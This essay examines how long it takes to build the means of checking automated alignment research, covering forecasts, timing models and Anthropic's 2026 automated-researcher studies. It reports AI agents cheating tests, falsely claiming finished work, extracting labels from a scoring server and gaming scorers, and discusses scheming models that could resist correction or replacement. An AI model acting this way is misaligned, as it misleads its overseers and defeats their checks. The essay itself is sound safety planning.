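# Lead times for building the means to check automated research

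## What has to be built, and how soon it may be needed

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. It includes behavioural tests for dishonesty, techniques for reading a model's internal workings, and theoretical work on what could go wrong with systems more capable than people. The field is young and has few experts, so several AI developers and researchers propose handing a growing share of the work to automated researchers, which are AI agents that come up with ideas, run experiments and report results with little human help.

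In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that working out how to safely build AI far more capable than people may take a huge amount of research. If AI labour speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on "slow, scarce humans", he expects the humans to run out of time. He proposes aiming first for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research as well as the top human experts. Building such AI should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and it would help with everything that comes after.

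*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes such a programme as a chain. In this sketch, developers start with agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that they are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The agents and human researchers then study the next generation of AI and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new model, which then helps assess its successor. Over time, people delegate more of the research.

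Every link in this chain depends on research from the link before it, so someone has to be able to tell which results are right. Current agents' reports of their own work can't be trusted without checking. According to company documents cited by Bowkis and colleagues, when given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Both models date from earlier in 2026 and have successors. Mistakes of this kind are still fairly easy to catch, but harder tasks will leave more room for mistakes that are harder to detect.

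Verification infrastructure is the people, data, tests and tools that researchers use to decide whether a result is correct. Each part has a lead time, the time from deciding to build it until people can rely on it. Some lead times may be longer than the time left before automated researchers do most of the research.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and late corrections

A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical theorem, has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well. Deciding what a paper's findings imply about the safety of a different, more capable model is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They note that fuzzy tasks are not always hard to check. Most people can tell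 whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are troublesome when human judgement errs systematically, because a second or third reviewer may then repeat the first one's mistake.

Many questions in alignment research are hard to answer by direct measurement. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, such as a higher score on a coding test. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will cause serious harm once deployed, but they cannot safely test this by giving it the chance to cause such harm. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and signals from inside the network, and then have to judge how well that evidence predicts how the deployed model will behave.

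A set of correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the ten are independent, the risk looks low. But if they all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

Other sciences have recovered from errors of judgement that lasted decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and this did no serious harm before the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, an assessment that is too optimistic can lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Lermen (2026) explains in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that this could be irreversible because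 a strongly superhuman system might misrepresent its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement. The company might then no longer be able to go back to an earlier model, retrain or pause.

This argument depends on the system being capable enough to resist. Developers can and do reverse their mistakes with today's models, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. So developers can still correct mistakes through experience, but they would lose that ability at about the point where the conclusions matter most.

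### What experiment and proof can settle

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it, which is a different distinction from the one between crisp and fuzzy. At one end are domains he calls "number go up", where a single quantity measures success, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Next comes normal science. Biologists and physicists routinely ask fuzzy questions, such as whether an experiment was good or whether an interpretation fits the other data. But they can also make predictions, run further experiments and, where the subject allows, use mathematics and formal logic. Carlsmith credits these methods for science's fairly strong record of reaching agreement, and notes that agreement is harder in fields that can use them less, such as economics, where controlled experiments are often impossible.

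The third kind is conceptual research, for which neither aid is available. People think about a question, argue, and come to a view, but no later result shows who was right. Philosophy and futurism are his main examples. In alignment, conceptual work includes identifying threats that nobody can yet test for, clarifying what a word like "agency" means, and making the overall case that a system is safe.

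Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking it and therefore about automating it. He worries more about the conceptual part, because people in such fields disagree so persistently. Some questions about deceptive AI were once purely theoretical but became testable as models improved. He also expects automated experimental work to help a great deal with evaluating conceptual work, for instance by testing methods of oversight at scale. But a safety case has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk, which he regards as at least partly conceptual work. Even if experiments can settle most individual results, people, or AI systems that people have good reason to trust, will have to make the final judgement.

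### The four components

Expert reviewers come first, because the other components depend on them to label results, write test problems and decide what a repeated experiment means. Reviewers are also the only component that can directly assess a purely conceptual argument. Carlsmith lists the shortages of experts who can give feedback and of examples of good work among the reasons automation could fail. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, and AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. A reviewer's verdict is therefore evidence about a result, but not ground truth, which is an answer known to be correct that can be used to score judgements.

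A human-verified result set is a collection of research results that people have checked and labelled as holding or failing. It supplies the ground truth needed to measure how often a reviewer, human or AI, accepts a false result or rejects a true one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related experiment to simulate a future in which specialists can no longer judge the research themselves. It would use tasks that specialists can judge and outsiders cannot, treat the specialists' answers as the truth, and measure how much a proposed method of AI assistance improves the outsiders' judgement.

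A labelled set loses value once models have seen the labels. The third component is therefore a set of secret test problems, whose makers keep the text or answers from AI developers and models so that a correct answer shows ability and not memory. One source is research that people finished after a model's training data ends. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to discover a new machine-learning technique that matched the gains from a recent human paper they had never seen. The paper's method trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts reached 15% of the paper's gains. The test covers only one innovation so far, and later models may well have the paper in their training data,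 in which case the test would no longer be secret.

Replication means repeating a study to see whether its result appears again. Its simplest form, computational reproduction, reruns the original code on the original data. Tools for both can expose invented numbers, programming errors and results that came from one lucky run. They suit the experimental side of alignment well, but they do not check whether the study was well designed. If an honesty test does not measure honesty, a perfect replication will return the same misleading score, so a reviewer has to catch the flaw.

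### What AI already does

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It reached that goal, according to its paper *Research acceleration* (2026). Such an intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, and were increasingly used for technical help and for monitoring experiments. Very little of their output was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

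Automation is uneven, according to later figures from OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

Judgement has lagged behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes more open-ended tasks that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, added to its test suite in November. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks are close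 to what a reviewer of alignment research does. As of December 2026, AI does much of the coding, debugging and monitoring, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

### When automated research may arrive

Published forecasts run from 2027 to 2032, and they do not all describe the same event. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In a May 2026 statement that Lermen quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% probability that AI research and development will take place with no human involved by the end of 2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a February research note with deliberately conservative assumptions, gives the latest date, with a median prediction of late 2032 for more than 99% automation.

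The newest forecast also gives the earliest date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human team and no AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

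METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds more than anything else. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

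Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, however, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to a report on automated research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank. The disagreement may depend partly on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that near-full automation is plausible at the end of 2027.

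The 2032 model predates the evidence of acceleration and was designed to be cautious. The 2027 forecast relies heavily on a single, partly secret assessment, and its authors published it quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. It seems reasonable to plan for 2028 while allowing for the date to be off by several years, mostly later.

All these dates are for automating AI research in general, and alignment research may be automated later. Lermen argues that automation favours capabilities research because its gains are easier to score. But if capabilities research speeds up first, stronger models will need safety assessments sooner, whoever writes them, so the deadline would be no later.

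The table shows when work would have had to begin on a component of the verification infrastructure with a lead time of four years.

| Forecast or target | Event | Date | Latest start for a four-year component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2023 |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near-full automation at Anthropic | End of 2027 | End of 2023 |
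| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under supervision | March 2028 | March 2024 |
| Clark, quoted by Lermen | AI research with no human involved (60%) | End of 2028 | End of 2024 |
| METR | More than 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 | Late 2028 |

If work on the component began in December 2026, it would be ready in December 2030. It would meet the last date with about two years to spare and miss all the others by two years or more. A component begun now would have to be reliable within fifteen months to meet OpenAI's target. Capable AI might shorten some of the building, which is the main argument for waiting. A late component would still be useful, since research will continue after 2028 and old results can be rechecked. But under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the first models to do most of the research would already have helped assess their successors, and developers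 would have had to decide on deployment without the component.

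## Whether to build now or wait for better AI

If a four-year component started now would be finished too late under most of the forecasts, that could be a reason either to start at once or to wait until AI can do four years' work in one. The choice depends on how much of the work AI can speed up and how likely that help is to arrive in time.

### Ord's reasons for early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when an hour of work on a distant danger is worth most. One consideration favouring later work is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. People who start early may work on the wrong problem, duplicate what others would have done anyway, or do by hand what later tools make easy.

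Four considerations favour earlier work. Course setting means finding that a field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it, which saves more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means building lasting abilities, for example by getting a degree, that are useful in every later year. Growth is work that increases the labour available later, such as raising money or bringing people into a field, and Ord thinks an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours later. Serial depth matters for tasks whose stages must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. These tasks need an early start because extra workers do little to speed them up. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of took at most a couple of years.

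He estimated that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early growth or course setting could be worth about ten times as much. He therefore recommended building general-purpose resources first and leaving most specialised work for later, except research that shows whether a risk is credible or wins a field academic respect.

The case for an early start is strongest for expert reviewers, one of the four components of verification infrastructure. Training them is self-improvement, and experienced reviewers can train others, which is growth. Their training also has serial depth, because people usually have to do research before they can judge it well. Nearsightedness matters less for reviewers, because someone who understands experiments on deception can also judge results that nobody foresaw. But Ord warns that a movement can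 grow too fast and lose its core values, and a pool of reviewers could similarly lose its standards.

Secret test problems are much more exposed to nearsightedness, because someone writing a test today has to guess what automated researchers will be doing in 2028. The test may also become too easy for newer models, or they may learn its answers. The best reason to write a few now is course setting, since a test that current agents fail shows developers which research they should not hand over to them yet. Replication tools are also easy to build too early, because next year's coding agents can probably write them more cheaply.

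There are reasons both to wait and to start building the human-verified result set now. The results that experts pick today may not resemble those that automated researchers will produce. But reviewers have to label the set before developers can use it to test AI reviewers, so waiting would delay those tests.

Ord was planning for some 25 to 35 years, because the survey he relied on gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. With two to six years left, nearsightedness counts for less, because automated research already partly exists and people can look at it. Growth also counts for less. If a pool of reviewers grew by 20% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would be 95 times as large after 25 years but only 1.4 times as large after two. Serial depth, which Ord trusted least, now matters far more, because a three-year chain of stages would have filled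 a small part of the period he had in mind but would use up half or more of the time left today.

### The case for postponing

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 essay on AI strategy, makes the general case for leaving work to later AI. It argues that people should concentrate on what they cannot postpone, because there are more open questions than people to work on them. It also argues that AI will at some point add so much capacity for this kind of thinking that an extra researcher's work today could turn out to be orders of magnitude less valuable, unless that work pays off before then or makes the AI help come sooner or work better.

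The essay dates the change to shortly after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. Its "eyeballed guess" is five years from now, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Until then, anyone who wants to work on a late-stage problem, such as aligning superintelligent AI, should first find a positive reason why it can't wait. The essay still recommends a low-effort first attempt at most questions, in case postponing them is a mistake.

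This argument is about questions, which people answer mainly by thinking, but verification infrastructure also takes trained people and trusted institutions, which more thinking does not directly produce. Some of the infrastructure also passes the essay's test for urgent work. The essay's list of early challenges includes making sure that AI systems help research "instead of burying us in convincing-seeming slop". If nobody can tell which results are good, a hundredfold increase in AI labour is worth far less than a hundredfold increase in good results. So the essay's reasoning supports having some means of checking in place before the labour arrives, though AI could still help to build it.

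### How long a task must be before waiting pays

In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues at the University of Arizona calculated, half as a joke, when waiting for a faster computer saves time. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* describes someone with a long calculation to run and a fixed budget for one computer. Under Moore's law, the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so a buyer who waits gets a faster machine, which may finish first despite the late start.

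Suppose that speed grows at a continuous rate g per year, and that the task would take N years at today's speed. After a wait of w years the new machine is e^(gw) times as fast, so the total time to finish is

T(w) = w + N·e^(−gw)

The slope of this function is 1 − gN·e^(−gw), which equals 1 − gN when w is zero. **Waiting brings the finish forward only if N is greater than 1/g**, because only then is the slope negative at the start. For such a task, the best wait is w = ln(gN)/g, where the slope reaches zero. The calculation then takes 1/g, however long it would have taken at the start.

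With an 18-month doubling time, 1/g is 26 months. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, a task would take 41.2 months if started at once. The best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which finishes 3.25 months sooner. *Simulations* (2012) restates the rule and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The same is true of any growth rate one assumes for AI.

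The essay's guess of a hundredfold increase in five years gives a rough value of g for AI. If the increase is steady and a task speeds up in proportion, which are both large assumptions, g is 0.92 per year and the threshold is about 13 months. The threshold falls to 4 months if the increase takes 1.5 years, and rises to 39 months if it takes 15. On the central guess, someone planning a two-year software project would finish soonest by waiting eight months before starting, which would take 21 months in total instead of 24.

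Even this small gain depends on the buyer in the 1999 paper being stuck with one computer. A team building a replication tool can start with today's model and switch to each new one. If the finished work carries over and switching costs nothing, a task begun now takes ln(1 + gN)/g years, which is always less than with a delayed start. The two-year project would then take about 14 months. For this kind of work, waiting saves money and effort but does not make the project finish sooner. Those savings still matter in a field with few experts, whose time has other uses.

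### Work that AI cannot shorten

The waiting rule also assumes that every part of the task speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, there is little point in paying for more manual searches for drug candidates today. But people's thinking and learning are hard to accelerate. In one of their thought experiments, a century of technological change happens at the normal speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold acceleration would feel roughly like this to people who did not speed up with it.

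They conclude from this that some preparation has to begin years ahead. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligent AI would not necessarily shorten that much. They also argue that people need training in advance. If humans stay in control, they will make important decisions using what they already know, and may not be able to catch up once change is under way. Building trust in AI advice may also take time. Their argument is about society as a whole, but reviewers of alignment research face the same delays on a smaller scale.

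A second formula covers tasks that AI speeds up only in part. Let L be the time a task takes with today's methods, s the share of that time that is human-bound, and a the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. If work starts only once the AI is available, it takes

L(s + (1 − s)/a)

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

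Two examples with assumed inputs show how human-bound work limits the time AI can save. In the first, training a reviewer takes five years, and 80% of that is human-bound. If AI speeds up the rest tenfold, training that starts late takes 5 × (0.8 + 0.02), or 4.1 years. In the second, building a set of replication tools takes two years, and only 10% of the work is human-bound. The same AI cuts that to 2 × (0.1 + 0.09), or 0.38 years (under five months).

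| Assumed task | Today | With a = 4 | With a = 10 | With a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer training (s = 0.8) | 5 years | 4.25 years | 4.1 years | 4.01 years |
| Tooling (s = 0.1) | 2 years | 0.65 years | 0.38 years | 0.22 years |

Faster AI hardly changes the first row, since even infinitely fast AI would leave four years of training. Lowering s, the human-bound share, would change it much more. If AI tutors and practice reviews cut s to 40%, training would take 2.3 years with the same tenfold AI speedup. Whether reviewer training can wait therefore depends mostly on how much of reviewers' judgement comes from years of experience and how much a good teacher could pass on faster.

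The formula also implies that waiting for the AI and then doing the whole task is faster than working throughout at today's speed only if the AI arrives within L(1 − s)(1 − 1/a), which is 0.9 years for the reviewers and 1.6 years for the tools. For training, starting now and adopting the AI when it arrives is faster still. If the tenfold AI is two years away and the part it can shorten comes last, reviewers who begin today would be ready in 4.1 years, and those who wait would be ready in 6.1.

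The speed-up may also be smaller than the AI's raw speed suggests. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagines, "quite optimistically", one year with AI that triples the pace of work and another with AI that multiplies it by ten. Without losses, those two years would produce 11 extra years' worth of progress. Greenblatt expects delays in putting the AI to use and difficulties specific to safety work to cut this to about six. The average speed-up over the two years would then be fourfold, as in the table's first AI column.

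### Building before the model arrives

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research sees such delays as a reason to prepare early. He distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out procedures that people have designed, from research automation, in which it also comes up with the ideas. In April 2025, he thought developers could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about automating research.

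He wants teams to have the pipeline ready before each new model comes out. In one example, they prepare tests for whether the model colludes with other models, deliberately underperforms, or is seriously misaligned. When the model arrives, they run the tests. If it passes, they put it to work the same day in safety procedures already in place, with a trusted model monitoring it.

Hobbhahn expects later AI to overtake almost all of this preparatory work, but he thinks it is worth doing anyway to gain a head start of a few months or years, so that each system can help make the next one safer. The waiting rule leaves out this benefit because it is based only on the date when the whole task is finished. If each generation of AI helps to assess its successor, as in the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, a crude tool that is ready in time can be more useful than a much better one that comes a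 generation late.

Some of the obstacles on his list have little to do with intelligence. Improving physical security can take months or years, and so can changing an organisation's culture. A safety method that uses a lot of computing power needs the company's agreement at a time when everyone wants that power. He also expects people to face thousands of AI-written proposals with little time to understand each one, while some of the AIs may be gaming the measures. Someone has to think about good measures well before then.

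*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is institutional capacity, and that smarter models will not remove it. The paper opposes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which holds that a lack of AI capability is what limits the research, so productivity will rise along with the risks as models improve. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this view that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

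In the second formula, this means that s is large for alignment research as a whole. But starting to train reviewers early makes sense even if the big version is right, because a 4.1-year training programme would not fit into a critical period of six to twelve months. The tools in the example above would fit, since they take under five months.

### Where the authors disagree

All of these authors expect AI to do much of the work eventually, and none wants to do everything now. They differ first over what is holding research back. The postponement essay relies on a very large rise in useful capacity as AI improves, while the ICML paper expects institutions to limit that rise.

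Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the bottleneck is human judgement, because few people are skilled at turning vague worries about AI into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. In March he thought it unlikely that within 18 months (by about September 2027) AI would replace people in judging whether a precise question captures the original worry. The models' weak results in METR's November tests of judgement fit that forecast so far. Africa wants the field to stop funding capacity for implementation, because AI is making implementation cheap, and expects senior researchers with good judgement to become more valuable. His view agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse's on reviewers but is in tension with Hobbhahn's on tooling, since Hobbhahn would have people build pipelines now and accept that most of them will soon be obsolete.

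They also disagree about how confident anyone can be that AI help will come in time. In a reply to the postponement essay, Ord considers a question on which AI has a 50% chance of doing more than 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance of adding little. Work on that question today keeps about half its value. The best project of one kind is often more than twice as good as the best of another, so halving the value may not change what someone should do. If the chance of AI help is 90%, the value falls about tenfold, which matters much more.

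Ord then works out how to divide effort among equally important topics. He assumes logarithmic returns, so after x units of work on a topic, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x. If q is the chance that AI will not overtake the work, the expected value of that unit is proportional to q/x. The best division makes this equal across topics, so x should be proportional to q. A topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken gets half as much work as one with no chance, and a topic with a 90% chance gets a tenth as much. This is more than the minimal hedge the essay recommends.

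For most topics, he finds it hard to be more than 90% sure that AI help will arrive in time. People outside the companies may not have access to the tools, people may need the answers earlier than expected, and AI's engineering abilities may improve well before its conceptual ones. Each of these could easily happen with alignment research. Outside reviewers depend on developers for access, a deployment decision can come at short notice, and AI is already much better at coding than at making judgments. Even replication tools, which AI will very probably be able to build, therefore deserve some work now.

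### When the arrival date is uncertain

The examples so far have used fixed dates, but Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) explains how to plan without one. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off, such as a book, keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that for people whose best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. His list of slow but potentially valuable projects includes training promising students in AI safety.

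These numbers are too generous for verification infrastructure. Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, which is a higher bar than automating AI research. His median date is 2038, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he still expects transformative AI in about a decade. Most forecasts for automated research are much earlier. If it had an 80% chance of arriving within five years, a component that takes five years to build would keep only 20% of its value, plus whatever it was worth if finished too late.

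That discount is a reason to spend less on slow components than on fast ones, but not to start the slow ones later. Delaying a four-year component from December 2026 to December 2028 moves its completion from the end of 2030 to the end of 2032. The delay does most harm if automated research arrives between those dates. Someone who gives that a 20% chance must weigh a 20% chance of missing a deadline that an early start would have met against what the delay saves.

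Waiting for a clearer forecast is also unlikely to help. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events happen, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. A team that needs five months to build a tool can wait for signs that automated research is close, if those signs come at least five months ahead. But nobody can count on the four years' warning needed for reviewers, so people have to decide about them while the date is still unclear.

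Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He adds that those already working on AI risk may be focusing too much on early arrival and neglecting projects that take five years or more. For verification, a hedge would combine rough versions of the tests and tools that could work by 2028 with reviewer training that might not help until after 2030. If automated research comes late, the reviewers will have more experience by then, but the tests will probably need replacing.

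## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and the tests they relied on

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents worked on numerically scored alignment research problems with little human help. The studies are a good test of how much checking automated research needs even under favourable conditions, and how much of that checking depends on work other people had finished years earlier.

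### April: one problem and one score

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The problem mirrors a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters, the strong student had four billion, and the student had to learn which of two chat replies was better. The agents tried to raise a number called the performance gap recovered:

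PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the same student reaches when it trains on the true answers. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the best possible accuracy scores 1.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, shared findings on a forum, and scored 0.97 after five more days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like a practice set.

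The team then tested the agents' methods in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at code. When the team applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. This was a single attempt with a crude way of reading the model's preferences, so it doesn't show that such methods fail at scale. But Wen and colleagues also observed that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents were working with.

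The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up or down. The team patched the environment, and the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Some of the maths and coding shortcuts also worked on test data drawn from harder or different problems, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed them.

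The team disqualified the cheating entries and recommended that future studies let agents work against several datasets at once and test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Anthropic also concluded more broadly that if agents can try a huge number of ideas cheaply, "the core bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluation" instead of coming up with ideas.

### August: ten alignment failures

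The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 28 August), adopted both recommendations. It covered ten well-studied failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up, got its code approved, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures.

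Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so uneven results lowered it. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

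The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a person roughly $150.

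This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. That is not surprising when a weak result on one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero and the researchers cannot fix it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs and the human ideas only 20%. Yet the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for methods, and people would refine the methods the agents find.

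### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

The team also tested a setup closer to the plan of having each generation of AI help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. It could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

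The result is striking for so little data, but both figures cover only the ten failures, and Anthropic's full training must address many more. The agent was also trying to improve scores on the same audit that produced the 65%, so that figure is weaker evidence than a result on an unseen test would be.

### Inherited tests

Nearly all the measuring instruments in the August study came from earlier work. The table lists the benchmarks' sources and how long before August 2026 each was first published.

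| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Benchmark hidden from them | Age in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval (Oct 2023), ELEPHANT (May 2025) | SYCON-Bench (May 2025) | 15–34 months |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench (Feb 2024), JailbreakBench (Apr 2024) | StrongREJECT (Feb 2024) | 28–30 months |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection (Oct 2023), Tensor Trust (Nov 2023) | InjecAgent (Mar 2024) | 29–34 months |
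| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI (Apr 2023), InstrumentalEval (Feb 2025) | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 18–40 months |
| Deception | MASK (Mar 2025) | DeceptionBench (Oct 2025) | 10–17 months |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth (Jan 2024), LLM-AggreFact (Apr 2024) | SummEdits (May 2023) | 28–39 months |
| Social bias | Reference letters (Oct 2023), hiring experiment (2004) | Scenes using WinoBias occupations (2018) | 34 months to 22 years |
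| Privacy violation | ConfAIde (Oct 2023), PrivacyLens (Sep 2024), PrivaCI-Bench (Feb 2025) | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench | 18–34 months |
| Reward hacking | Reward-choice tests (2024), rubric tampering (Jun 2024) | MACHIAVELLI (Apr 2023) | 26–40 months |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confidence tests (Jun 2023), LLM-Uncertainty-Bench (Jan 2024), AbstentionBench (Jun 2025) | SciQ (2017) | 14 months to 9 years |

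These benchmarks draw on 28 publications with a median date of February 2024, so the typical source was two and a half years old. Three date from before 2023 and mainly supplied raw material rather than ready-made tests. The other 25 appeared between April 2023 and October 2025. Of the 28, 11 had been published by the end of 2023 and 21 by the end of 2024.

To check that a method hadn't damaged a model's general abilities, the team used three more public tests: MMLU (college-level knowledge), GSM8K (school maths) and IFEval (following instructions). They also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic had already released in late 2025. In Petri, one model invents scenarios and holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model then scores the worst thing the tested model did. Nobody used Petri to choose a method in the main study, so it served as the final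 test, but in the Opus 4.8 trial the aim was to improve the Petri score itself.

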